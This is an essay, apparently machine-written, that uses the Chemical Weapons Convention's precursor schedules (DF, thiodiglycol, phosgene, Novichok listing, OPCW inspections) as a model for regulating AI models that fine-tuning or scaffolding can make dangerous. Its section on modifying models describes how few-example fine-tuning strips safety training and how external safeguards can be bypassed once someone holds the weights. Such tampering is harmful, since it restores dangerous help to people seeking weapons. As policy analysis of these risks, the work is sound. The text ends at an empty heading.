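# The Chemical Weapons Convention's precursor schedules as a model for AI models one step from danger

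## How the Convention ranks chemicals, and how AI models are modified

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, in force since 1997, whose member states agree never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they possess. It covers the ingredients of these weapons as well as the finished agents. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements it. To direct inspections, the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how close they are to being a weapon and how much lawful use they have. People who write rules for artificial intelligence face a roughly similar problem, because somebody else can take a model that was safe enough when its developer released it and make it dangerous with a little more work.

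### What counts as a chemical weapon

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. It defines a precursor as any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in making a toxic chemical, by whatever method. This includes reactants used many steps before the last one, even if nearly all of the world's supply goes into paint, as well as those used in the last step.

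Article II defines one kind of precursor, the key component, separately because of how binary munitions work. The OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, explains that a binary shell or bomb may hold a non-lethal chemical until someone adds a second chemical shortly before firing. A key component is the precursor that does most to determine the toxic properties of the final product and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals in the system. The Convention treats each component as a chemical weapon, whether or not anyone has assembled the munition, so a state cannot store the two halves in different buildings and claim to own no weapon.

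The definition of a precursor, read on its own, would cover much of the chemical industry. The general purpose criterion prevents this by counting a toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare. The treaty bans any other purpose rather than listing forbidden ones, so even a previously unknown compound becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone makes it to poison people.

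The words about type and quantity, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, matter because intent is hard to inspect. An inspector cannot see what a factory owner intends but can compare the tonnes in the warehouse with the tonnes the factory could plausibly use. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a commentary from India's national authority for the treaty, notes that the rest of the definition also depends on intent, because munitions and equipment count as chemical weapons only when someone has specifically designed them for that use.

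### The three schedules

No inspectorate could monitor every chemical that meets the definitions in Article II, so the schedules list the ones to monitor. Each schedule has its own declaration and inspection requirements. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* opens with guidelines for deciding which schedule a chemical belongs in. For precursors, these guidelines are mostly based on two considerations.

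| | Closeness to a weapon | Lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | May serve as a precursor in the "final single technological stage" of making a Schedule 1 toxic chemical, wherever that stage takes place | Has "little or no use" for permitted purposes |
| **Schedule 2** | May serve as a precursor in "one of the chemical reactions at the final stage" of forming a chemical in Schedule 1 or in part A of Schedule 2 | Industry does not make it in "large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes |
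| **Schedule 3** | Poses a risk through its "importance in the production" of chemicals in Schedule 1 or in part B of Schedule 2 | Industry may make it in "large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes |

In the left-hand column, Schedule 2 refers to "one of" the reactions at the final stage, which implies that a final stage can contain several. A chemical that enters at that stage could therefore qualify for either Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 on grounds of closeness, so some other criterion has to decide between them. Importance in production is a ground for both Schedule 2 and Schedule 3, but Schedule 2 requires a "significant" risk. Schedule 3 also covers chemicals further from a weapon than the other schedules do. Part B of Schedule 2 lists precursors, so a chemical can enter Schedule 3 because it matters for making a precursor, two steps from any weapon.

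The right-hand column also uses two measures, usefulness for Schedule 1 and the volume of commercial production for Schedules 2 and 3. A chemical with a small lawful market fits best in Schedule 2.

Other criteria cover chemicals that are themselves toxic, and the grade often depends on a single word. The risk is "high" for Schedule 1, "significant" for Schedule 2 and "a risk" for Schedule 3. The chemical's toxicity and other properties "would" enable its use as a weapon under Schedule 1, "could" under Schedule 2 and "might" under Schedule 3. A chemical can also qualify for Schedule 1 before anybody has used it, if its structure closely resembles that of an agent already on the list and its properties are or should be comparable. A history as a weapon is a criterion for Schedules 1 and 3 but not for Schedule 2.

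Each of the Convention's three schedules has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, so even Schedule 1, the strictest, lists precursors as well as nerve agents. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition that predates later additions, has eight entries for toxic chemicals and four for precursors in Schedule 1, three and eleven in Schedule 2, and four and thirteen in Schedule 3. Precursors make up 28 of the 43 entries, though some entries cover whole families of compounds, so these are not counts of individual chemicals.

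The criteria "shall be taken into account" when states consider a listing, but the guidelines assign no scores and set no number of criteria that a chemical must meet. They also contain no rule for a chemical that is very close to a weapon and has a large lawful market. Member states have to use their judgement in such cases, and two reasonable delegations could reach different conclusions.

The schedules identify chemicals for verification and, according to the Annex, "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine, for example, appears in none of the three schedules, although armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. A waterworks may lawfully keep a large stock of it, but an armed group that fills shells with it holds a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. According to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*,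 each member state must ensure that people use all toxic chemicals and precursors only for permitted purposes, whether or not they are listed. The prohibition therefore still applies to chemicals that the schedules leave out of inspection.

### Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide

Phosgene has killed more people in war than most of the chemicals ranked above it. German forces first released it on 19 December 1915, injuring more than 1,000 British soldiers and killing more than 100. According to *Mechanism of Phosgene-Induced Acute Lung Injury and Treatment Strategy*, a medical review, phosgene made up a quarter of the chemical agents that the armies of the First World War produced and caused 85 per cent of the deaths from those agents.

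Phosgene is also a major industrial chemical. *Phosgene-Induced acute lung injury* (Cao, Zhang and Shen, 2022) puts annual production at about 12 million tonnes and cites an estimate of 18.6 million tonnes by 2030. Manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics, pesticides and dyes, and Cao, Zhang and Shen call it indispensable in making medicines.

Hydrogen cyanide has also been used both as a weapon and in industry. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Cyanide Fact Sheet* (2014) records that French and British forces dropped cyanide bombs in the First World War, to little effect, and that Japan had cyanide in its arsenal in the Second. Germany murdered people in the Holocaust with Zyklon B, an insecticide that contained hydrogen cyanide. In 2003, the thirteen largest manufacturers made 2.019 billion pounds of the chemical (a little over 900,000 tonnes) for industrial customers. *Hydrogen Cyanide*,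 a page from the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, lists fumigation, electroplating, mining and the production of synthetic fibres, plastics, dyes and pesticides among its uses.

Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are both in part A of Schedule 3. Past use as a weapon is not enough to put a chemical in Schedule 1. Phosgene clearly meets that criterion, and its toxicity would also support a listing, but it does not meet the criterion of "little or no use". It fits the guidelines for Schedule 3 almost word for word, since they describe a chemical that armies have used and that industry may make in large commercial quantities. The same reasoning applies to hydrogen cyanide.

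One can object that this ranking gets the danger backwards, because a thief or a government seeking poison gas would look first at chemicals shipped in bulk, which are in the lowest schedule. According to the OPCW's fact sheet, the negotiators wanted a comprehensive definition of chemical weapons but took care not to hinder legitimate uses unnecessarily. Rules strict enough for sarin would be close to unworkable for a plastics feedstock. The general purpose criterion partly answers the objection, because phosgene diverted to an attack is a chemical weapon whatever its schedule. But when inspection is light, the ban depends on somebody noticing the diversion.

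### How people modify AI models

An AI model that writes text or computer code consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output for any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international scientific assessment, uses "open-weight" for a model whose weights anyone can freely download. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share the altered copy, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send their requests to the developer's servers.

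*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. An ability that worries the developer of a closed model is therefore likely to appear soon in a model that anyone can modify.

Developers build a model in phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text supplies most of its abilities, and further training shapes how it responds, including which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, done by someone else or for another purpose. It changes the weights and usually costs a small fraction of the original training. Most fine-tuning is ordinary commercial work. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that drafts follow the house style. Fine-tuning does not always require open weights, since some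 developers of closed models sell it as a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that several of the papers it cites demonstrated tampering through such services.

Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure without changing its weights. For example, a program might let a model search the web, run the code it has written, read the error messages and try again. The word also has a second use, which can confuse newcomers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies "scaffolding-based" to protective add-ons, such as a second model that screens users' prompts for malicious intent and checks the answers before they are sent.

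Those add-ons are safeguards, measures that stop a model from using or revealing an ability it has. Some safeguards, like trained refusals, are in the model's weights. Others, like the screening model, are outside the weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass them. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely on safeguards in the weights, whose effectiveness is limited by how well they resist later fine-tuning.

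Some protective work falls outside safeguards in this sense. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* groups the technical methods by stage of a model's life: training data curation, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. A developer who curates the training data to leave out dangerous material is trying to keep an ability from forming, whereas a trained refusal holds back an ability the model already has.

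A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law treats a model as dangerous. A developer might state that a model crosses the threshold if it can give an untrained person substantial help towards making a biological weapon. Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which version testers examine. A model that refuses every dangerous request may seem harmless as released but be well over the threshold once the refusals are removed, so a threshold is of little use unless it specifies whether the safeguards are on or off.

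### Adding an ability and removing safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three ways malicious users can modify an open-weight model: they can train it to do better at harmful tasks, strip out protective code, or undo its safety training. All three make the model more dangerous. The first adds harmful capability and the other two remove safeguards, though discussions of open weights often treat them all as one thing.

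Adding an ability means training a model to do something it could not do before. For example, a model that has never seen the specialist material a task requires might fail at the task even without refusing, then succeed once someone trains it on that material. Removing safeguards restores access to an ability that the model gained in pretraining but was later trained to refuse to use. An outsider may find it hard to tell the two apart, because fine-tuning can do either, and in both cases a model that gave no dangerous help now gives it.

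Article II defines two terms for its rules on industry that also fit two ways of modifying an AI model. In the OPCW's text, production is the formation of a chemical through chemical reaction, while processing is a physical operation, such as extraction or purification, that does not convert the chemical into another one. Adding an ability to a model resembles production because it creates something that did not exist before, and the starting model stands to the result as a precursor stands to an agent. Removing safeguards resembles processing because the ability is already there. A toxic chemical in a mixture is a toxic chemical before anyone purifies it, and Article II makes no exception for how it is packaged. A model with a dangerous ability behind its refusals therefore corresponds to the finished agent, and calling it a precursor would rank it too low.

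The distinction matters because the available measurements suggest that removing a model's safeguards takes less effort than teaching it knowledge it lacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the related capabilities through fine-tuning as protective techniques applied after pretraining did. Presumably the models with only the later protection still had much of the relevant knowledge, while the filtered model had to learn it from the new data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. These figures measure different things, and the filtering result concerns a single subject,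 so they don't show how large the difference in effort is.

Researchers are working on tamper-resistant training, which aims to make removing safeguards "more comparable to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning", in the words of the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. According to the framework, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found this work promising but so far hard to make robust. If it succeeded, removing safeguards might take as much effort as adding an ability. The two would still be different kinds of modification, but the difference would matter less to anyone assessing how near a given model is to misuse.

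In practice, the line between adding an ability and uncovering one is blurred, because abilities come in degrees. A model may contain scattered pieces of the knowledge that a task requires, and a little fine-tuning may pull them together, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. Testers can modify the model as an attacker would and see what it can then do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires this, and adds that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A tester who fine-tunes a model and gets a dangerous result has learnt that fine-tuning can make the model dangerous, but may not have learnt whether the ability was already there.

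Scaffolding, the software that lets a model search the web or run code, does not change the model's weights, but a model with tools may complete a task that the model alone cannot. In that sense, scaffolding adds an ability. The closest analogy in chemistry is a binary munition, which holds two chemicals that form a poison when mixed. The analogy is loose, because the second chemical is there to make poison, whereas scaffolding mostly serves people doing ordinary work.

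A model one step from danger is below a capability threshold when released but crosses it after cheap fine-tuning or scaffolding. The Convention classes a precursor by how close it is to danger and how much lawful use it has. Should developers and lawmakers class such models the same way, and attach duties to them before anyone modifies them to cross the threshold?

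## Two precursors one step from a weapon, in two classes

Methylphosphonyl difluoride, usually called DF, is about one step away from sarin, a nerve agent. Thiodiglycol is about one step away from sulfur mustard, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Sarin and sulfur mustard are both in part A of Schedule 1, but their precursors are in different schedules even though they are about equally close to a weapon. DF is in part B of Schedule 1, while thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, and a factory may use it by the tonne. The difference is mostly because thiodiglycol has lawful uses in ink and textile dyeing, while DF has almost none.

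### DF and binary munitions

Sarin kills in tiny amounts and degrades in storage, so an army that stockpiles it has to protect its own soldiers from leaks. Binary munitions avoid this problem. A binary sarin shell carries DF and an alcohol in separate containers, and the two mix on the way to the target. DF is poisonous, but much less so than sarin, and soldiers can store and ship the two containers separately. The United States manufactured binary sarin shells in the late 1980s, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the Convention.

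A rule that applied only to factories would not have covered shells like these. A government could have argued that its plants made DF but no sarin, since the sarin would form only inside a shell in flight. The negotiators closed that gap in the OPCW's guidelines for Schedule 1, which cover a precursor used in the final stage of making an agent, whether that stage takes place "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere".

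Syria's arsenal consisted largely of DF. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. The OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014) reports that a US ship loaded 581 tonnes of DF in early July 2014 and that its crew had destroyed it all by the middle of August, in international waters, while inspectors watched continuously. In a statement from the same month, the OPCW (2014) put the ship's total cargo at 600 tonnes, including 19.8 tonnes of ready-to-use sulfur mustard. DF made up about 97 per cent of that cargo and about 45 per cent of everything Syria had declared. Inspectors counted the DF in Category 1, along with the finished mustard.

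Sarin's other component is a common industrial alcohol, which is on no schedule. Arms Control Today's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship* reports that about 130 tonnes of it were destroyed inside Syria. The general purpose criterion covered that stock because the government had kept it for making sarin. Adding the alcohol to a schedule would bring a huge number of ordinary businesses under inspection and probably catch very little, since anyone who could get DF could easily find the alcohol. Controlling DF makes more sense because it is hard to get and has no innocent buyers.

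### Thiodiglycol and Iraq's purchases

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ballpoint-pen inks, as a solvent in dyeing and printing textiles, and in making some plastics and lubricants. These markets are modest for the chemical industry, but large enough that an order for several tonnes need not look suspicious. Singapore Customs (2025), in a licensing guide, describes Schedule 2 chemicals as having a "moderate number of commercial applications", which fits thiodiglycol.

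Iraq took advantage of this trade during its war with Iran in the 1980s. It relied heavily on imported thiodiglycol to make sulfur mustard, and it bought chemicals partly through a state pesticide enterprise, which was a plausible customer. Western companies and middlemen supplied it, and few governments restricted such exports in the early years of the war. In 2005, a court in The Hague convicted the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol.

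In 1984, United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iranian forces, and several governments began to require licences for precursor exports. Their lists differed, so a buyer turned away in one country could try another. Australia proposed that the exporting states align their controls, and fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. They became known as the Australia Group, which still meets. It has no treaty or inspectors. Its members agree on a common list of goods, and each member decides under its own law whether to license a particular sale. DF, thiodiglycol and phosphorus trichloride are on the list.

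An exporter can refuse an order for DF almost immediately. With thiodiglycol, the exporter has to find out what the buyer makes and whether the amount ordered fits that use. This applies the Convention's test of type and quantity to a purchase order, and a buyer with a good cover story may well pass it.

### How far lawful use explains the ranking

The place where the last step happens cannot by itself explain why DF and thiodiglycol are in different schedules, because the guidelines for Schedule 1 treat a shell and a plant the same way. It does affect how much time other countries have to notice. DF needs only a shell and a second liquid to become sarin, whereas an army with thiodiglycol still needs a plant to make the mustard before it can fill any weapons.

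A history as a weapon does not cleanly separate DF from thiodiglycol either. States stockpiled DF for binary munitions, which counts towards Schedule 1. But Article II treats any precursor held for weapons as a chemical weapon, so Iraq's thiodiglycol would seem to meet the same criterion. Thiodiglycol clearly fails another Schedule 1 test, which is that a chemical has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Putting it in Schedule 1 would have shut down the lawful trade, because the rules there do not permit uses such as making ink.

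Phosphorus trichloride, in part B of Schedule 3, has a much larger market than either DF or thiodiglycol. Chemical companies make it in bulk as a starting material for herbicides, flame retardants and plastics additives. It is also important in making nerve agents, but it is used at an earlier step than DF. Because it is both further from a weapon and more widely used, its placement in Schedule 3 doesn't show which consideration matters more. Comparing DF with thiodiglycol is a better test because they are about equally close to a weapon.

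### What each schedule requires

The table shows how the Convention's Verification Annex applies to the three precursors. Under the treaty, a plant site may contain several plants. The tonnages are yearly.

| | DF (Schedule 1) | Thiodiglycol (Schedule 2, part B) | Phosphorus trichloride (Schedule 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted purposes** | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | Any purpose the Convention permits | Any purpose the Convention permits |
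| **National ceiling** | 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together | None | None |
| **Plant site must declare** | At almost any scale, with an exemption for small laboratories | Above 1 tonne produced, processed or consumed | Above 30 tonnes produced |
| **Routine inspection** | Systematic, with instruments on site | Above 10 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes, by random selection |
| **Transfers abroad** | To member states only, with 30 days' notice | To member states only | To any state, with an end-use certificate for non-members |

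The rules for DF amount to a ban with narrow exceptions. Under the treaty text, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, a state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (protective purposes would include testing gas masks). Its total holdings, agents and precursors combined, may not exceed one tonne at any time, and Syria's DF alone was 581 times that limit. A state also may not acquire more than one tonne in any year.

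A state that wants to produce Schedule 1 chemicals must make most of them at one small facility, which it must declare at least 180 days before opening. The Annex caps the volume of the vessels there. The state may approve other facilities to make up to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes do not have to make declarations and receive no routine inspections.

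National law can be stricter than the Convention. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*, anyone in Britain needs a licence to produce, acquire, possess, use, import or export a Schedule 1 chemical, and the licensing rules also cover chemicals with the same kind of structure.

The rules for thiodiglycol emphasize record-keeping more than permission. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets no limit on how much a country may make or use. But once a plant passes one tonne, the declaration for its site must include its owner and location, the exact amounts of the chemical, and its purposes, including the types of product it goes into and the types of customer who buy it. The thresholds are lower for toxic chemicals in part A of the schedule, at 100 kilograms for most and one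 kilogram for those marked with an asterisk.

At sites above ten tonnes, inspectors make a first visit to judge how risky the site is. They consider the quantities in storage, the plant's capacity and how easily somebody could convert it to making or filling toxic chemicals. Their assessment helps the OPCW decide how often to return. The OPCW must give 48 hours' notice, and a visit lasts up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

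For phosphorus trichloride, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets a declaration threshold thirty times higher and an inspection threshold twenty times higher than those for thiodiglycol. The inspected state gets 120 hours' notice, and the inspection lasts at most 24 hours. Companies report their output in broad ranges, the highest of which is "above 100,000 tonnes". Each year, a country can receive a combined total of no more than three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared Schedule 3 sites and sites making unscheduled organic chemicals, or 20 inspections if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites would therefore receive at most eight inspections, and one with 1,000 at most 20.

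The two inspection regimes also have different aims. At a thiodiglycol plant, inspectors check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, compare the plant's figures with its declaration, and look for evidence that someone has diverted the chemical to a prohibited use. The treaty requires the plant to give them access to its records for this. At a phosphorus trichloride plant, they check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, but detecting diversion is not a listed aim, and they see the records only if the inspected state agrees that it would help. A company that made phosphorus trichloride honestly but sold some of it to a weapons programme elsewhere could pass this inspection.

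Trade rules loosen in the same order. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before DF crosses a border, and the receiving state may not transfer it to a third state. The Annex requires no such notice for thiodiglycol, but member states may trade it only with one another. Phosphorus trichloride may go to a non-member if that state certifies the quantity, the end use and the end user, and promises not to transfer it again.

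The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, lists only four countries outside the treaty as of September 2025: Israel, which has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Had the treaty existed in the 1980s, its ban on selling thiodiglycol to non-members would have applied to Iraq, which joined only in 2009. The ban does not prevent sales to a member state that is cheating, so the exporting country has to catch those orders through its own licensing.

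### Six plants under the thresholds

Suppose three plants, each alone on its site, use thiodiglycol to make ink, and three others produce phosphorus trichloride. All six plants handle the same amount per year.

| Plant | Declares its site? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Thiodiglycol, 0.8 tonnes | No | No |
| Thiodiglycol, 3 tonnes | Yes | No |
| Thiodiglycol, 12 tonnes | Yes | Yes |
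| Phosphorus trichloride, 25 tonnes | No | No |
| Phosphorus trichloride, 60 tonnes | Yes, as "30 to 200 tonnes" | No |
| Phosphorus trichloride, 300 tonnes | Yes, as "200 to 1,000 tonnes" | Yes, if the draw selects it |

Every government must report national totals for each chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, so even the smallest plant of each kind contributes to the reported figures. In its guidance, the UK government asks for figures from any organisation that produced, processed, consumed, imported or exported a Schedule 2 chemical in the past year, and says that supplying them does not automatically make the organisation subject to inspection. The government contacts about 350 organisations each year, according to its *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

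A user of thiodiglycol could stay under the thresholds by splitting the work among several sites. Fifteen sites using 0.8 tonnes each would use 12 tonnes in total, as much as the plant that inspectors visit, but none would have to be declared. The national total would include all 12 tonnes, but the OPCW could not tell from it where the chemical was used.

If the site that had handled 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol stopped using the chemical, it would stay open to inspection for another three years, because the rule covers the three previous calendar years. The rule for phosphorus trichloride covers only the previous year. Its declarations are also much less precise, so the owner of the 300-tonne plant could raise output to 900 tonnes and still report the same range.

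The phosphorus trichloride figures also hold only if the plants make the chemical themselves. Schedule 3 requires site declarations only from producers, so a factory that bought 300 tonnes and turned all of it into something else would not have to declare its site for that use. A thiodiglycol user passes the declaration threshold at a little over one tonne, whether it makes the chemical or buys it. The gap in Schedule 3 is arguably serious, because anyone who diverts a precursor to a weapon has to consume it somewhere.

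The main defence of the lighter rules is that anyone who diverted phosphorus trichloride would still have to take it through further stages to make a nerve agent, and chemicals made later in that process can come under stricter schedules. Inspectors might catch the programme at one of those stages, but they would have to be in the right building, and the operators of a secret plant would not declare it.

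### Inspections and what they detect

The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and the end of August 2025, according to its background paper. The OPCW (2025) breaks down the 2024 inspections in its report on that year.

| Type of site | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days | Average per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 20.8 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18.0 |
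| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 9.8 |
| Other chemical production | 137 | 1,141 | 8.3 |
| **Total** | **200** | **2,223** | **11.1** |

More than two-thirds of the visits went to plants in the last category, which make organic chemicals that are on no schedule. The system covers these plants because of what their equipment could do; the UK government (2016) describes them in its inspection guidance as having "versatile production capabilities".

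With only ten Schedule 3 inspections in a year worldwide, the owner of the 300-tonne plant can expect years to pass between visits but cannot predict when one will come. Random selection provides some deterrence at low cost, but it is a weak check on any one plant.

The number of inspections is recovering slowly. In November 2025, member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The 2027 figure would restore the pre-pandemic level. India's statement to the same conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), had urged the organisation to maintain that level. The budget decision also recorded that 32 states were behind with their contributions.

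Inspectors can visit only the sites that governments declare. The OPCW (2025) found that 88 states declared facilities or activities for 2023, 68 of them on time. As of July 2025, 118 of the Convention's 193 members had fully adopted rules requiring companies to report on Schedule 2 chemicals, and 13 had done so in part (OPCW, 2025). About 60 had no such rule on record. Many of these may have no relevant industry, but without a reporting requirement their governments have little means of knowing whether such an industry exists.

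The OPCW can also check trade figures. Governments report their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals country by country, so the OPCW can compare what the exporting country reports shipping with what the importing country reports receiving. A mismatch may point to a diversion, but it can equally come from a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, which the two countries may count in different years.

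These figures don't give a detection rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many diversions went unnoticed. A clean record from 4,891 inspections could mean that almost nobody diverts declared chemicals, or that the people who divert them keep them away from declared sites.

Any member of the treaty that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. This is the Convention's strongest instrument, but according to the background paper, no state has ever asked for one. Governments may be reluctant to make a public accusation that an inspection could fail to support, or to invite one in return.

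Syria is the best-documented case of a member that cheated. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that the government amended its first declaration during 2014, adding a twelfth production facility and three research sites. The United States said it was "profoundly skeptical" that Syria had no records to back up the declaration. The OPCW verified in January 2016 that all the declared weapons were gone, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It also documented many uses of chemical weapons after Syria joined. The background paper concludes that the former government continually tried to mislead the organisation about the extent of its programme.

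The inspectors were not fooled, but they could not settle the matter while that government was in power. Since it fell in December 2024, some of the evidence has come from insiders. The OPCW (2026) reports that the former government's own chemical weapons experts told it about a site in Syria in August 2025. The site held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, and the inspectors had to wait until 2026 for conditions safe enough to visit. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the council restored rights and privileges that member states had suspended in 2021 over the former government's use of chemical weapons.

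## The Novichok agents and the slowness of the list

A nerve agent that nobody has listed can escape the Convention's routine checks. The Novichoks, which Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s, stayed unlisted for more than twenty years. Western governments knew about them before the Convention took effect in 1997, but member states added them to Schedule 1 only after an attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018.

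### Why the agents stayed off the schedules

"Novichok" is Russian for "newcomer" and covers several families of related chemicals. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, Western governments did not try to include these chemicals when they negotiated the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources, and because they feared that publicising a new class of nerve agent would help other countries make it.

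The second reason became somewhat weaker in 2009, when Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published what he said were the agents' structures. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the claims in 2011 but had no way to confirm them. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the published structures were inconsistent and that most came with no experimental data. The governments that might have settled the matter kept what they knew secret, and Russia has always denied making the agents.

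On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived. On 30 June, Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same nerve agent, and she died on 8 July. The UK blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

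In April 2018, Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules, and Russia asked the OPCW's Director-General to draft a change. But only a member state can formally propose one, and none did so until October.

### The procedure for changing the schedules

Amending the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard. A single negative vote at a special conference blocks an amendment, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. Article XV provides a quicker way to change the schedules. The table shows the time limits and how they applied to a joint proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

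| Stage | Time limit | Joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A member state submits a text | None | 16 October 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018, day 59 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, day 90 |
| Any member state may object | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April 2019 |
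| After an objection, the Conference of all member states decides | Its next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The change enters into force | 180 days after the Director-General gives notice of approval | 7 June 2020 |

If the Council recommends a change and no state objects in time, the change is approved without a vote of the full membership. A single objection sends the decision to the Conference, which normally meets once a year. The Conference tries to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. A state can also object when the Council recommends rejecting a proposal, which leaves the proposal pending until the Conference meets.

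Both kinds of objection occurred in 2019. The Council had recommended the joint proposal by consensus, although Russia dissociated itself from the decision. Russia had submitted a rival five-part proposal, which OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) dates to 29 November 2018. The Council rejected Russia's proposal in February 2019 because members could not agree that one part met the guidelines for Schedule 1. Russia then objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal.

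Russia dropped the disputed part in September 2019. Two months later, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, as OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) records. By then, tests had confirmed what the Salisbury chemical was and that it was on no schedule, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

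If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have entered into force around mid-October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by about eight months. But the delay also led to the addition of chemicals that the joint proposal had left out, including another Novichok.

The new entries took effect 826 days after the Salisbury attack. The first 226 of those days passed before any state submitted a proposal. The objection period and the standard wait for entry into force would have taken nine months even if the Director-General and the Council had each responded on the day they received the proposal, though states can agree on a different wait. Still, the procedure caused much less of the delay than governments did by choosing for decades not to start it.

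National rules took even longer. The version of the schedules in the regulations of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security dates from January 2021. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes came into force for Canada. Under Article XV, the changes bind every member at the same time, so the later dates presumably reflect domestic steps.

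The long notice also gave states time to close facilities. Former Soviet weapons scientists say the first Novichoks came from a research centre at Shikhany. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new rules do not require a state to declare a facility it has already dismantled. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, the listing did not oblige it to declare the site.

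### What the states added and left out

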